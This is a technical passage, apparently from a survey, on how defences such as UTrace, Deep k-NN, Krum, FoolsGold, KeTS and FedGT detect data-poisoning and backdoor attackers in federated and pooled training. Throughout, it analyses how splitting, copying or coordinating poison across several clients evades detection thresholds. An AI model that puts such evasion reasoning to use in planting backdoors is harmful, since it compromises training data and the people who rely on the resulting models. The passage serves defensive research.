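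The BadNets recall figures count against the simple version. If honest clients' raw scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that one honest client in a thousand exceeds lies at a z-score of about 2.54 for ten clients. At most one client in ten can exceed that in any run, which puts a ceiling on recall:

| Attackers among ten | Highest z-score they can all reach | Highest possible recall | UTrace, subpopulation | UTrace, BadNets |
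|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 1.53 | 33% | 47% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 25% | 24% | 95.5% |

UTrace's recall is above the ceiling in five of the eight cases. To catch all four BadNets attackers, the threshold would have to be below 1.22, and about 12% of honest clients would exceed that in clean runs. So either Rose and colleagues standardised the scores in some other way or their clean scores were far from a bell curve. A scale that attackers can increase, but not enough to cap their own scores, would fit both the BadNets recall and the falling false positive rates.

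Recall could also fall without any distortion. UTrace averages each client's 32 highest-scoring samples, and the top 32 tend to score higher when they come from a larger set. If the scores of poisoned samples follow a bell curve, the top 32 of 1,000 average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 32 of 250 average 1.6. Dividing a subpopulation attack among four clients would therefore lower each attacker's score by about 0.6 standard deviations, even though each still has far more than 32 poisoned samples. This effect may well contribute to the drop in recall, but it doesn't explain why ten extra honest clients raised recall from 24% to 90%, or why unlearning's false positive rate fell.

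*KeTS* (2025) found that the performance of existing federated learning defences declined substantially as the percentage of attackers rose, and attributed this to malicious updates skewing the statistics those defences rely on. But each added attacker sent more malicious updates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing a fixed amount of poison among more clients.

### Thresholds that attackers find harder to move

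One remedy is to replace the average with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that the two agree for a bell curve. A few extreme scores then have limited effect. The table assumes a large number of honest clients whose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attackers who all score 8 or all score 20:

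| Attackers' part of all clients | z-score, attackers at 8 | Median-based score, attackers at 8 | Median-based score, attackers at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 6.9 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

With a threshold of 3.09, the z-score misses the attackers in every row. The median-based score detects attackers at 8 until they reach 40% of clients, and detects attackers at 20 throughout. Adding attackers still lowers each one's score, but a strong enough signal remains detectable, much as BadNets did in UTrace's tests.

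Median-based scaling also has drawbacks. With only ten clients, the median distance varies a lot between clean runs, so the threshold has to be higher to keep false accusations rare. If most honest clients happen to score almost the same, the median distance is close to zero and scaling makes trivial differences enormous. The method also fails when attackers make up half of the clients. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated learning without a central server, has the same limitation. It derives its reference from the participants, and neither it nor any of the methods it was compared with remained effective once attackers controlled half of the network.

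A trainer can avoid that limit by taking the average and spread, as well as the threshold, from models trained without attackers. Four attackers at 8 would then still score 8. But somebody has to supply data known to be clean and train on it many times. With ten clients and one error per model, it takes 100 models just to expect one honest score above a one-in-a-thousand threshold. Scoring several errors per model helps, though those scores are not independent. Training that many models is impractical under secure computation. Rose and colleagues compare the work of preparing approximate unlearning on CIFAR-10 to a full training run, and that preparation took 696 hours when the servers followed the protocol honestly and 2,734 hours with protection against servers that cheat.

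Clean runs may also be a poor guide to a poisoned model, since unlearning produces excess false positives on BadNets. Rose and colleagues attribute these to the backdoored model's unusually small loss on the harmful output. When the investigator unlearns an honest client, that loss can vary over several orders of magnitude, so some honest clients look extreme by chance.

A fixed threshold also lets each attacker do some damage undetected. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) simulated about a million users who send anonymised messages from which a server computes statistics. No model is trained, but the filtering problem is similar. The filter caught almost none of the corrupted users when each sent only a few malicious messages. When each sent more than the threshold, the filter identified them and the error in the statistics dropped sharply. Adding attackers who each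 stay below the threshold can therefore increase the total damage without detection.

It may sometimes be better to tolerate the damage from attackers who keep their updates within the normal range than to tighten the threshold. In *PoCQ*'s tests with four attackers among 20 participants, these attackers did less harm than the defence did by rejecting honest updates. The gap shrank as attackers were added.

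Filtering without a clean reference can also remove clean data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of captioned images by looking for groups of examples that share suspicious patterns, such as a repeated phrase, and uses the collection itself to determine how much to remove. On three collections with no poison, it removed between 5% and 10% of the examples. On a mixture of four clean sources, which could represent four innocent clients, it removed 20% of the examples overall, including 41% of the examples from one source and 6% of those from another.

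*KeTS* analyses each client's updates independently instead of comparing clients with each other. Its performance declined only slightly as the percentage of attackers rose. When attackers stopped attacking and began to send honest updates, it detected the abrupt change and set all their trust scores to zero. The method needs a series of updates from each client, so it doesn't work for pooled data that arrives once.

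The last option is to give people the ranking, since the detectors rank clients well, and let them investigate from the top. UTrace flagged none of the four Witches' Brew attackers, but its average precision was 0.91, which is roughly what results when attackers rank first, second, third and sixth. With that ranking, a reviewer who checked the top six clients would have examined all four attackers.

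A ranking puts some clients at the top even when nobody has attacked, and it gives no point at which the reviewer should stop. The reviewer must also be able to recognise poison, which is hardest with clean-label attacks such as Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, where thresholds did worst. In private training, the reviewer would have to see data that the system is designed to hide. Review is therefore most practical when there are few clients and a person can see the poison.

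### When several attacks share one dataset

All of UTrace's recall figures concern one attack at a time. When a dataset contains several, a single recall figure can hide the complete failure to detect one of them. Li and colleagues tested this by putting 600 poisoned examples into collections of 100,000 and varying how many attacks they came from. Their filter removed 5% of the collection each time:

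| Mixture | Poison found overall | Attack that the filter missed | Recall for that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attacks, equal amounts | 52% | Patch backdoor | 4.7% |
| Four attacks, equal amounts | 70% | BadCLIP++ | 0.7% |
| Four attacks, unequal amounts | 86% | BadCLIP++ | 0% |

The overall recall for two attacks follows from the recall for each. In both four-attack mixtures, the filter found at least 90% of the poison from each attack except BadCLIP++. The filter got no better at finding BadCLIP++ poison when the amounts became unequal, but overall recall rose from 70% to 86%, mainly because BadCLIP++ contributed a smaller share of the poison.

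Going from two attacks to four made one attack easier to detect and another harder. The filter found all of the poison from BadCLIP++ and from the patch backdoor when each was tested alone. With two attacks, it found all of the BadCLIP++ poison and almost none from the patch backdoor. With four, the patch backdoor contributed half as many examples, yet the filter found at least 90% of them and missed BadCLIP++ instead. The result depends on which attacks are present and in what amounts, probably because the filter selects a single suspicious set and has no way to ensure that it includes every attack.

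These were different attacks with different aims, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when several clients divide one attack. The filter also screens data before training, whereas a traceback that started from a BadCLIP++ error would at least search for the right poison. But overall recall has the same problem when it is measured over clients. If two groups of two attackers poison the same model, a recall of 50% could mean that the investigator has found one member of each group, or both members of one group and neither member of the other.

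Even when a filter has high recall for a single attack, that attack may still work. Li and colleagues' filter found 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. When they removed exactly those examples, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 81% when they removed nothing. Removing the remaining 9% of the poison as well reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

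## Nearest-neighbour detectors and groups of attackers

*Nearest-neighbour detectors* look for samples or clients that differ from those closest to them. Unlike influence-based detectors, they don't need a harmful output, so a trainer can use them for screening. Splitting a fixed amount of poison among more clients doesn't change the number of poisoned samples, so a detector that compares samples should find as much poison as before. But a detector that compares clients has to find more attackers, each of whom contributes less.

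### Comparing labels between neighbouring samples

Before a neural network chooses a label for an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers called *features*. Images that the network treats as similar have features that are close together. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep k-NN, a method that finds the *k* training samples whose features are closest to a given sample's and counts their labels. If another label is more common among them than the sample's own, the method discards the sample.

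The attacks studied are targeted and clean-label. To make a model classify a particular airplane as a frog, the attacker supplies images that look like frogs and carry the label "frog", but whose features resemble the airplane's. Most of their nearest neighbours are therefore airplanes, so the majority vote is "airplane" rather than "frog".

In the 2019 tests on CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images from one such attack and 0.6% of the clean images. Against another attack, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. A simpler method, which removes the samples furthest from their class average, also did well against the second attack but removed only 395 of the 800 poisoned images in the first.

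These figures don't depend on who supplied the images. If ten clients had each contributed a tenth of the poison, each image would still have had the same neighbours and received the same votes.

A more serious limitation is that both tests used features from networks trained on clean data. A trainer who has only the clients' data can't be sure of having such a network. A network trained on poisoned data may place poisoned samples among clean samples with the same label, and the vote would then fail to flag them.

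Attacks have also improved since 2019. Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, report that a clean-label attack called Bullseye Polytope can evade Deep k-NN. Their alternative takes the training samples with the label the model wrongly gave to the misclassified image, divides them into two clusters, and treats one cluster as poison. On a single pool of CIFAR-10 images, it found 95% of the poison with 99% precision. However, the paper is inconsistent about which cluster to treat as poison. It is the one closer to the misclassified image in the introduction, but the one further away in the method section.

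### When poisoned samples outnumber clean neighbours

Deep k-NN can fail completely if there is enough poison in one place. Peri and colleagues advise setting *k* above 2*n*, where *n* is the number of poisoned samples. To check this, suppose that all *n* lie close together and that every other neighbour belongs to the class of the image under attack. Each poisoned sample then has *n* − 1 poisoned neighbours and *k* − (*n* − 1) clean ones. The clean neighbours win the vote if

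*k* − (*n* − 1) > *n* − 1, or *k* > 2*n* − 2

The published condition is therefore slightly stricter than it needs to be. Peri and colleagues' illustration has *k* = 3 and two poisoned samples, and it works even though *k* is less than 2*n* = 4. If each sample counted as its own neighbour, which their pseudocode doesn't rule out, the poison would have one more vote and the condition would be exactly *k* > 2*n*.

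With *k* = 50 and attackers who each *add* five poisoned samples to the same area, the vote changes as follows:

| Attackers | Poisoned samples | Poisoned neighbours of each | Clean neighbours of each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 46 | All discarded |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 26 | All discarded |
| 6 | 30 | 29 | 21 | All kept |

Recall falls from 100% to 0% when the sixth attacker joins. If five attackers had instead split the original five samples, the vote would still have been 46 to 4.

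A larger *k* lets the method withstand more poison but also makes it discard more clean data. Peri and colleagues tested this with five poisoned images and 50 images in each class. Detection approached its maximum at *k* = 10, but the defence worked on all eight network designs only when *k* was at least 50. They recommend setting *k* between one and two times the size of a class. When *k* was more than four times the class size, the method discarded so much clean data that the model's accuracy dropped sharply.

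Even a large *k* doesn't help if the clean neighbours have different labels. Suppose a poisoned frog's ten neighbours are four poisoned frogs, three airplanes and three birds. "Frog" wins with 40% of the vote, although *k* satisfies the condition. Peri and colleagues rarely saw more than two classes in one neighbourhood, but that may not hold for a backdoor that puts the same wrong label on images from many classes.

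The clean class may also be too small to win the vote. When the class of the image under attack had less than about 70% as many samples as the others, the defence worked less often. Duplicating that class's samples until the classes were the same size solved the problem.

*Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) studies mistaken labels in general, and its analysis of finite datasets also depends partly on how spread out the wrong labels are. Attackers can change this spread by coordinating which samples they poison, but dividing the same samples among more clients does not change it.

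### Counting flagged samples for each client

To identify attackers, a trainer with pooled data could count how many of each client's samples the detector flags. Suppose it finds 60% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean samples, and each client holds 5,000 samples. An honest client then has 50 flagged samples on average, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 · 0.01 · 0.99), or about 7. A client with *m* poisoned samples has on average

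0.6 · *m* + 0.01 · (5,000 − *m*) = 50 + 0.59 · *m*

The table divides 500 poisoned samples equally among the attackers. It sets the threshold so that about one honest client in a thousand exceeds it:

| Attackers | Poisoned samples each | Flags each | Standard deviations above the honest average | Recall for attackers | Poisoned samples found in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 345 | 42 | almost 100% | 300 |
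| 10 | 50 | 79.5 | 4.2 | 84% | 300 |
| 50 | 10 | 55.9 | 0.84 | 1% | 300 |

The detector finds 300 poisoned samples in every row. But with fifty attackers, each attacker has only about six extra flags, too few to stand out from the ordinary variation between honest clients.

Flagging fewer clean samples would help more than finding more of the poison. If the detector found all of the poison, each of the fifty attackers would be 1.4 standard deviations above the average for honest clients, instead of 0.84. If it still found 60% but flagged only 0.1% of clean samples, each would be 2.7 standard deviations above.

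Dividing the poison among attackers matters much less if a reviewer can recognise it on sight. Each of the fifty attackers has ten poisoned samples, and the chance that the detector flags at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%. The reviewer would have to look through about 56 flagged samples per client to find the poison. This calculation assumes that the detector flags each poisoned sample independently, which is doubtful when poisoned samples share neighbours. It also doesn't apply to clean-label poison.

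The figures in the table also assume that all honest clients have the same rate of false flags. An honest client with unusual data might have 2% of its samples flagged, or 100 samples, which is more than the average for each of the ten attackers. Deep k-NN could wrongly flag many more samples from a client that supplies most of a rare class. If *k* is more than twice the size of that class, samples from other classes may outvote those from the rare class, and the method may discard nearly all of the rare class's clean samples.

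### How dilution hides an update

In federated learning, the server can compare only the clients' updates. A simple detector measures each update's distance from the average and flags the clients whose updates are farthest from it.

Let *h* be the average honest update, and let *h* + *D* be the update from a client whose data are all poisoned. If each client takes a single training step, its update is an average over its samples. A client with a poisoned fraction *p* therefore sends, apart from random variation,

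(1 − *p*) · *h* + *p* · (*h* + *D*) = *h* + *p* · *D*

The poison moves the update by only *p* times the full displacement *D*. (With several local steps, this is only approximately true.)

Whether the server notices depends on how much honest updates vary. Take a model with 100 parameters, in which each parameter of an honest update varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between an honest update and the average is then about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. If *D* has length 20, the poison adds 400 · *p*² to this squared distance on average. The last column shows what a detector could achieve if it knew the direction of *D* and measured only the shift in that direction:

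| Poisoned part of the client's data | Added to squared distance | In standard deviations | Shift in standard deviations, direction known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 28 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 6.25 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.2 |

When the attack in the earlier example is split four ways, from 50% to 12.5% each, each attacker's displacement falls to a quarter, but the evidence from squared distance falls to a sixteenth. A detector with a one-in-a-thousand threshold would catch a lone attacker almost every time, but each of the four less than 1% of the time.

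A detector that knew the direction would still catch each of the four about 28% of the time. Influence scores have a similar advantage because the harmful output shows which direction to examine. Dilution weakens them too, but this example suggests it weakens distance scores faster.

### When attackers are each other's neighbours

Some detectors compare each client with its *k* nearest neighbours instead of with the average of all clients. This makes sense when honest clients form several groups, but it also means that attackers who resemble one another can make each other look normal.

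In the 100-parameter example, two honest updates are typically about 14 apart. Suppose that the attackers' data are entirely poisoned, and that they send nearly identical updates, 1 apart from each other and 22 from every honest update. With *k* = 3, each attacker's average distance to its nearest neighbours is:

| Attackers | Distances to the three nearest clients | Attacker's average | Honest client's average |
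|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22, 22, 22 | 22 | 14 |
| 2 | 1, 22, 22 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 22 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 14 |

A lone attacker stands out, but two attackers barely do. When there are four, each attacker's nearest neighbours are all other attackers, so the detector rates them as the most normal clients in the system. This is another form of masking, and it doesn't require dilution. Each attacker in the table contributes a full attack, so adding or copying poison works as well as splitting it.

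### Krum's larger neighbourhood

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied how a server could combine updates from *n* clients when up to *f* of them might send anything. They showed that a single attacker can control a plain average. They also found that choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others tolerates one attacker but not two.

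For example, suppose eight honest updates are at 0 on a line, an attacker's update is at 1,000 and an accomplice's is at 111. The squared distances from the accomplice's update to the others add up to about 889,000, compared with about 1,012,000 for an honest update. The distant attacker has moved the mean close to the accomplice's update, so the server chooses that update.

Their solution, *Krum*, ignores the most distant updates. It gives each client the score

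score(*i*) = sum of ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *g*ᵢ

and uses only the update with the lowest score. It requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so attackers must make up slightly less than half of the clients. An attacker has at most *f* − 1 accomplices, which leaves at least *n* − 2*f* − 1 honest clients in its neighbourhood. With 20 clients and *f* = 4, the neighbourhood has 14 members, at least 11 of them honest. Four attackers can no longer vouch for each other without anybody else.

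Using the distances from the previous example, the scores for four attackers are:

| Clients | Neighbours counted | Attacker's score | Honest client's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 3 · 1² + 11 · 22² = 5,327 | 14 · 14² = 2,744 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 · 1² + 2 · 22² = 971 | 5 · 14² = 980 |

With 20 clients, Krum easily rejects the attackers. With 11, it selects one of them by a narrow margin, even though 11 clients are enough to satisfy the condition. With 10 clients, four attackers are too many for the condition to hold.

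The 11-client result doesn't contradict Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the chosen update points in roughly the right direction on average, not that it comes from an honest client. The guarantee also requires honest updates to come from the same distribution and to vary little, and they must vary less to protect against more attackers. For 20 clients, the formula limits the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to about 15% of the gradient's length when *f* = 1, 10% when *f* = 4 and 3.5% when *f* = 8.

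The larger neighbourhood does little to counter dilution. If 12.5% of each attacker's data is poisoned and attackers' updates vary as much as honest ones, the average squared distance between an attacker's update and an honest one rises from 200 to about 206. Summing 14 such distances doesn't make this 3% difference easy to see, because the variation in the attacker's own update affects all of them.

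*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different version of Krum, which ignores *f* updates instead of *f* + 1. Its bound on the squared error is proportional to the variance among honest updates, multiplied by

κ = 6 · (1 + *f* / (*n* − 2*f*))

For 20 clients, κ is 6.3 with one attacker, 8 with four and 18 with eight, so the bound becomes looser as the number of attackers grows. It is looser still when honest clients' data differ.

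### Treating similarity as suspicious

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested Multi-Krum, which removes the *f* clients with the highest scores and averages the rest. They gave each of ten honest clients images of one handwritten digit and added attackers who labelled images of 1 as 7. Without a defence, one attacker caused the model to classify 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%.

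Multi-Krum worked until attackers made up a third of the clients, then failed, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of attackers. Krum's condition allowed up to seven attackers alongside the ten honest clients, or 41% of all clients. But Multi-Krum removed honest clients because their updates differed widely, while the attackers' updates were similar to one another.

Fung and colleagues' alternative, *FoolsGold*, assumes that honest clients with different data send different updates, while attackers with a common goal send similar ones. It reduces the influence of similar clients in several steps:

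1. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, since a single round may be too noisy to show a common goal.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals and notes each client's highest similarity to any other.
3. It "pardons" clients who resemble an attacker less than the attackers resemble each other. If client *i*'s highest similarity is *v*ᵢ, and another client *j* has a higher value *v*ⱼ, FoolsGold multiplies client *i*'s similarity to client *j* by *v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ.
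4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and rescales the results so that the largest is 1. Then it stretches them so that low values become 0 and high ones become 1. These are the weights for combining the updates.

At the default setting, and if rescaling changes nothing, a client with a similarity above 0.62 has no influence and one below 0.38 has full influence. Suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.65 to one of them. Both attackers get a weight of 0. Without pardoning, the honest client would also get 0. Pardoning lowers its similarity to 0.65 · 0.65/0.95, or 0.44, which raises its weight to about 0.7.

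Pardoning can't help two honest clients who resemble each other as closely as the attackers do. Two hospitals with similar patients could have a similarity of 0.95, and FoolsGold would then give both a weight of 0. The risk is to honest clients who are more alike than the rest, because rescaling would restore everyone's full weight if all clients were equally similar.

FoolsGold's results improved as more attackers joined, unlike those of most detectors, which do worse. In the 2018 tests, it stopped 990 attackers in a system with only ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. On a set of network-traffic records, it mistook an honest client for the only attacker's accomplice and penalised it. When a lone attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model answer "7", FoolsGold prevented the attack, but accuracy fell below 80% because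 the model no longer recognised many genuine 7s.

Dilution didn't help the attackers in these tests. When five attackers mixed correctly labelled data into their poison, so that between 20% and 80% of their data was poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. This is promising for FoolsGold, but diluting the poison also weakened the attack, and the researchers didn't add attackers to compensate. They measured the attack's success, not how many attackers FoolsGold identified.

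Attackers who know about FoolsGold can make their updates deliberately dissimilar. Fung and colleagues found that this could succeed, but at the most cautious setting they describe, it took at least ten attackers for every honest client whose data opposed the attack. Attackers could also hide a shared goal behind differences in unimportant model parameters. Comparing only the most important 10% of parameters stopped this kind of evasion, but comparing only 1% began to make honest clients look as if they were colluding.

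Because FoolsGold misses lone attackers, Fung and colleagues combined it with Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker. When a lone attacker and a group of five attacked at the same time, the combination stopped both, which neither method did by itself.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold is hard to scale because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 10,000 clients, it has to compare about 50 million pairs and store a history for each client.

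### When honest clients' data differ

The more honest clients differ from each other, the harder it is to find attackers by distance, whether the attackers dilute their poison or send similar updates so that each has close neighbours. If honest updates in the 100-parameter example varied twice as much, the half-poisoned client's distance score would fall from 7.1 standard deviations above the honest average to 1.8. If the direction of the poison is known, the client's score would fall from 10 to 5.

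An honest update is now about 28 from another honest update and about 28 from a fully poisoned attacker's update, so even a lone attacker no longer stands out. Krum also begins to favour the attackers' updates, which score lower because they are closer to each other than honest updates are. With 20 clients, four of them attackers, an attacker's score is 3 · 1² + 11 · 28², or about 8,600, compared with about 11,000 for an honest client.

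FoolsGold usually benefits from such differences because they make honest updates less similar. In Fung and colleagues' main comparison, each honest client held a different digit, which suited FoolsGold and was especially hard for Multi-Krum. They also varied how much data clients had in common, and FoolsGold kept the attack's success rate below 1% throughout. But they reported only the attack's success rate for those tests, so the results don't show how many honest clients lost influence.

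### Following each client's own history

*KeTS*, which judges each client separately, starts every client with a trust score of 1. After each round, it calculates a penalty from the client's latest two updates,

penalty = (1 − cosine similarity) + distance between the updates

and subtracts a tenth of it from the score. A steady client with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and a distance of 0.05 loses 0.01 per round. An erratic one with a similarity of 0.2 and a distance of 0.7 loses 0.15, so its trust runs out after seven rounds. If the similarity is negative, trust drops to zero immediately. KeTS then looks for a gap in the distribution of trust scores and combines only the updates from clients above it.

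The researchers tested KeTS against six attacks that lower a model's general accuracy by manipulating updates directly, with 20% of clients as attackers. On MNIST, the model's accuracy stayed above 82% under every attack, compared with 84% with no attack. KeTS did better than Krum, FLTrust and two rules that take the median or trimmed average of each parameter. As clients' data differed more, accuracy fell under Krum and the median and trimmed-average rules but remained stable under KeTS.

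KeTS is well suited to detecting these attacks because they recalculate the malicious update every round, which makes the attackers' updates erratic. A client that trains normally on poisoned data sends consistent updates, and *KeTS* acknowledges that such a client would look benign. KeTS could therefore miss this client whether it holds all of the poison or a small part.

In one test, attackers trained normally and then reversed the sign of their updates, which pushed the model in a consistently wrong direction. The model reached 30% accuracy on pictures of clothing with KeTS alone and 69% with Krum. An extended version of KeTS reached 73% by also checking whether each update agreed with the previous change to the shared model. That check reintroduces a comparison with other clients and assumes that fewer than half of them are attackers.

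### Comparing influence and distance on the same attack

None of the studies described so far compares an influence-based detector with a nearest-neighbour detector on the same attacks while varying the number of attackers, though other studies may have. Rose and colleagues varied the number of attackers but compared UTrace only with approximate unlearning. *KeTS* varied the percentage of attackers but compared only defences that examine updates, and none of those defences traces a harmful output.

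Fung and colleagues ran the closest test in their 2018 paper. They applied Reject on Negative Influence (RONI) to the attack that labels 1s as 7s, with ten honest clients and five attackers. RONI tests an update on a trusted set of examples and rejects it if it makes the model worse.

RONI gave negative scores to all five attackers but also to nine of the ten honest clients. Each honest client had examples of only one digit, so its update made the model worse at recognising the others. Only the honest client that held the 1s, whose data opposed the attack, had a positive score. FoolsGold, which compares updates with each other, kept the success rate of label-changing attacks by five attackers on the same digits to 2% or less.

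This result favours FoolsGold for that arrangement of data, but it is weak evidence about traceback. RONI measures an update's effect on general accuracy, while methods such as UTrace and FLForensics measure its effect on a specific harmful output. The test also used five attackers in every round, so it doesn't show whether RONI would have done better or worse with one or ten.

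## Detecting attackers as a group

When attackers are redundant, removing any one of them doesn't stop the attack. Removing all of them together would stop it and expose them, but the investigator doesn't know which clients to remove.

### Removing several clients together

There are 4,845 ways to choose four clients out of 20, and about 75 million ways to choose five out of 100. If testing each choice took a one-hour training run, testing them all would take 202 days with 20 clients and about 8,600 years with 100. The investigator also doesn't know how many attackers there are, and testing every set of up to four among 20 clients would take 6,195 runs.

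The search is shorter when the attackers have little more poison than the attack needs. If six attackers each hold 50 poisoned documents and the attack needs 250, removing any two of them leaves 200, and the attack fails. Of the 190 possible pairs among 20 clients, only the 15 made up of two attackers stop the attack when removed, and together they include all six attackers and nobody else. Copying the poison makes the search much harder. If four of the 20 clients are attackers and each holds a copy of all the poison, removing three or fewer clients never stops the attack, and only one of the 4,845 possible sets of four does.

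The greedy procedure, which removes the highest-scoring client and then rescores the rest, is cheaper. Removing four of 20 clients in this way takes at most 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 = 74 runs. The table follows the six attackers, using the earlier invented figures in which the attack's chance of success rises gradually with the amount of poison:

| Attackers already removed | Poisoned documents left | Chance that the attack works | Fall after removing one more attacker |
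|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 98% | 10 points |
| 1 | 250 | 88% | 38 points |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 150 | 12% | 10 points |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | about 2 points |

At first, each attacker's score is only 10 points, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. After the investigator removes one attacker, the others' scores almost quadruple. They then fall again because the attack has stopped working, so an investigator who relies on these scores will probably identify three or four of the six attackers.

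When four attackers hold identical poison, the greedy procedure cannot distinguish them from the other clients, because every client scores zero until three of the four have been removed. An investigator choosing at random would have a 1-in-285 chance of picking three attackers in a row.

### Comparing clients against random subsets

Statisticians have tried to avoid this problem by measuring each sample's influence within many random subsets of the data. By chance, some subsets will leave out most of the other samples that hide its influence. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) develops a procedure of this kind, called MIP, for linear regression with very many variables.

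For each sample, MIP draws random subsets of the other samples, each typically containing about half of the data. It measures how much adding the sample to a subset changes the correlations between the outcome and the explanatory variables, and averages the squared changes to get a score for that subset. It then records the sample's highest score across all subsets (Max) and its lowest (Min).

Max helps against masking, because a single subset with few other outliers is enough to reveal an outlier. Min helps against *swamping*, in which outliers distort the data so much that ordinary samples look influential. An ordinary sample may score highly in a subset full of outliers but should score low in a cleaner one. MIP uses both numbers to select a set of samples that probably contains no outliers, then tests the remaining samples against it.

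Zhao and colleagues' theorems show what each number can detect. Measure an outlier's strength on a scale where an ordinary sample exceeds 1.96 one time in twenty. If all outliers are equally strong and each subset contains half of the data, these strengths are enough for detection in large datasets:

| Outliers' part of the data | Strength needed, Max (if one subset has no other outliers) | Strength needed, Min |
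|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 1.96 | 3.27 |
| 40% | 1.96 | 9.80 |

In simulated data with strong masking, a leave-one-out method had much lower recall than MIP, whose recall rose to 100% as the outliers became more extreme. In data with strong swamping, the leave-one-out method eventually flagged almost every ordinary sample, while MIP flagged fewer than 5%. On a real gene-expression dataset, Max flagged eleven samples, while Min and MIP flagged the same seven. Nobody knows for certain which samples in that dataset should count as outliers.

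Zhao and colleagues studied samples in a regression, not clients who poison a neural network. To apply the idea to clients, suppose that four of 20 hold identical poison, and an investigator tests one of the four against random sets of ten other clients. About 8.7% of these sets contain none of the attacker's three accomplices, so drawing fifty sets gives a 99% chance of getting at least one such set. Adding the attacker to it introduces a backdoor, which exposes the attacker.

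When six attackers have split the poison, clean subsets don't help because one attacker's 50 documents can't plant the backdoor on their own. An attacker's influence appears only in a set that contains exactly four of the other five attackers. About 16% of random sets of ten meet this condition, so the highest score can still reveal the attacker. The investigator doesn't need to know in advance whether the attackers copied or split their poison.

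Testing 20 clients against 50 subsets each, with and without the client, takes 2,000 training runs. Using each client's highest score from 50 noisy tests also raises honest clients' scores. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, flagging only one honest client in a thousand requires raising the threshold from 3.09 standard deviations for a single score to about 4.1 for the highest of 50.

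Random subsets also become less useful as the number of attackers grows. With 20 attackers holding identical poison among 100 clients, a random set of 50 excludes all 19 accomplices of a given attacker about once in six million draws. A random set of ten excludes them about 11% of the time, but a model trained on so few clients may perform poorly.

### Group testing

*Group testing* was designed to find a few infected people without testing everyone separately. A laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears the whole group. Each test has two possible outcomes, so even with perfectly reliable tests, distinguishing 4,845 possible sets of attackers takes at least 13 tests, and distinguishing 75 million takes at least 27. These minimums are far fewer than the retraining runs in an exhaustive search.

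*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing to federated learning with secure aggregation. The server puts clients in overlapping groups, sees only each group's combined update, and tests it for signs of poisoning. It then works out from the results which clients are likely to be attackers, excludes them and trains with the rest.

The smallest example has five clients and two groups. Group A contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and group B contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only group A tests positive, the negative result for group B clears clients 2, 3 and 5, so the attacker is client 1, client 4 or both. If both groups test positive, no client is cleared, because the attacker could be client 2 alone or there could be one attacker in each group.

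Adding a group C with clients 3 and 4 gives every client a different pattern of results:

| Client | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | negative | negative |
| 2 | positive | positive | negative |
| 3 | negative | positive | positive |
| 4 | positive | negative | positive |
| 5 | negative | positive | negative |

With reliable tests, the server can now identify any lone attacker, but it can fail when there are two. Suppose the server flags the single client that would explain the results, or flags every client if all three groups test positive. If clients 1 and 5 are the attackers, groups A and B test positive, which is the same pattern client 2 would produce alone. The server flags client 2, which is honest, and misses both attackers.

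This rule gives the wrong answer for all ten possible pairs of attackers. The server flags every client for five pairs, finds only one of the two attackers for four, and flags only client 2, which is honest, for the remaining pair. More groups and better decoding would help, and FedGT, by Xhemrishi and colleagues, takes its groups from error-correcting codes. But FedGT also flags every client if all groups contain an attacker and test positive, which becomes more likely as the number of attackers grows.

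Using more groups also weakens privacy. In the example, the server at first learns only sums over at least three clients, but with group C it learns the combined update of just two. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the level of privacy depends on the smallest set of clients whose updates the server can isolate by adding and subtracting group totals.

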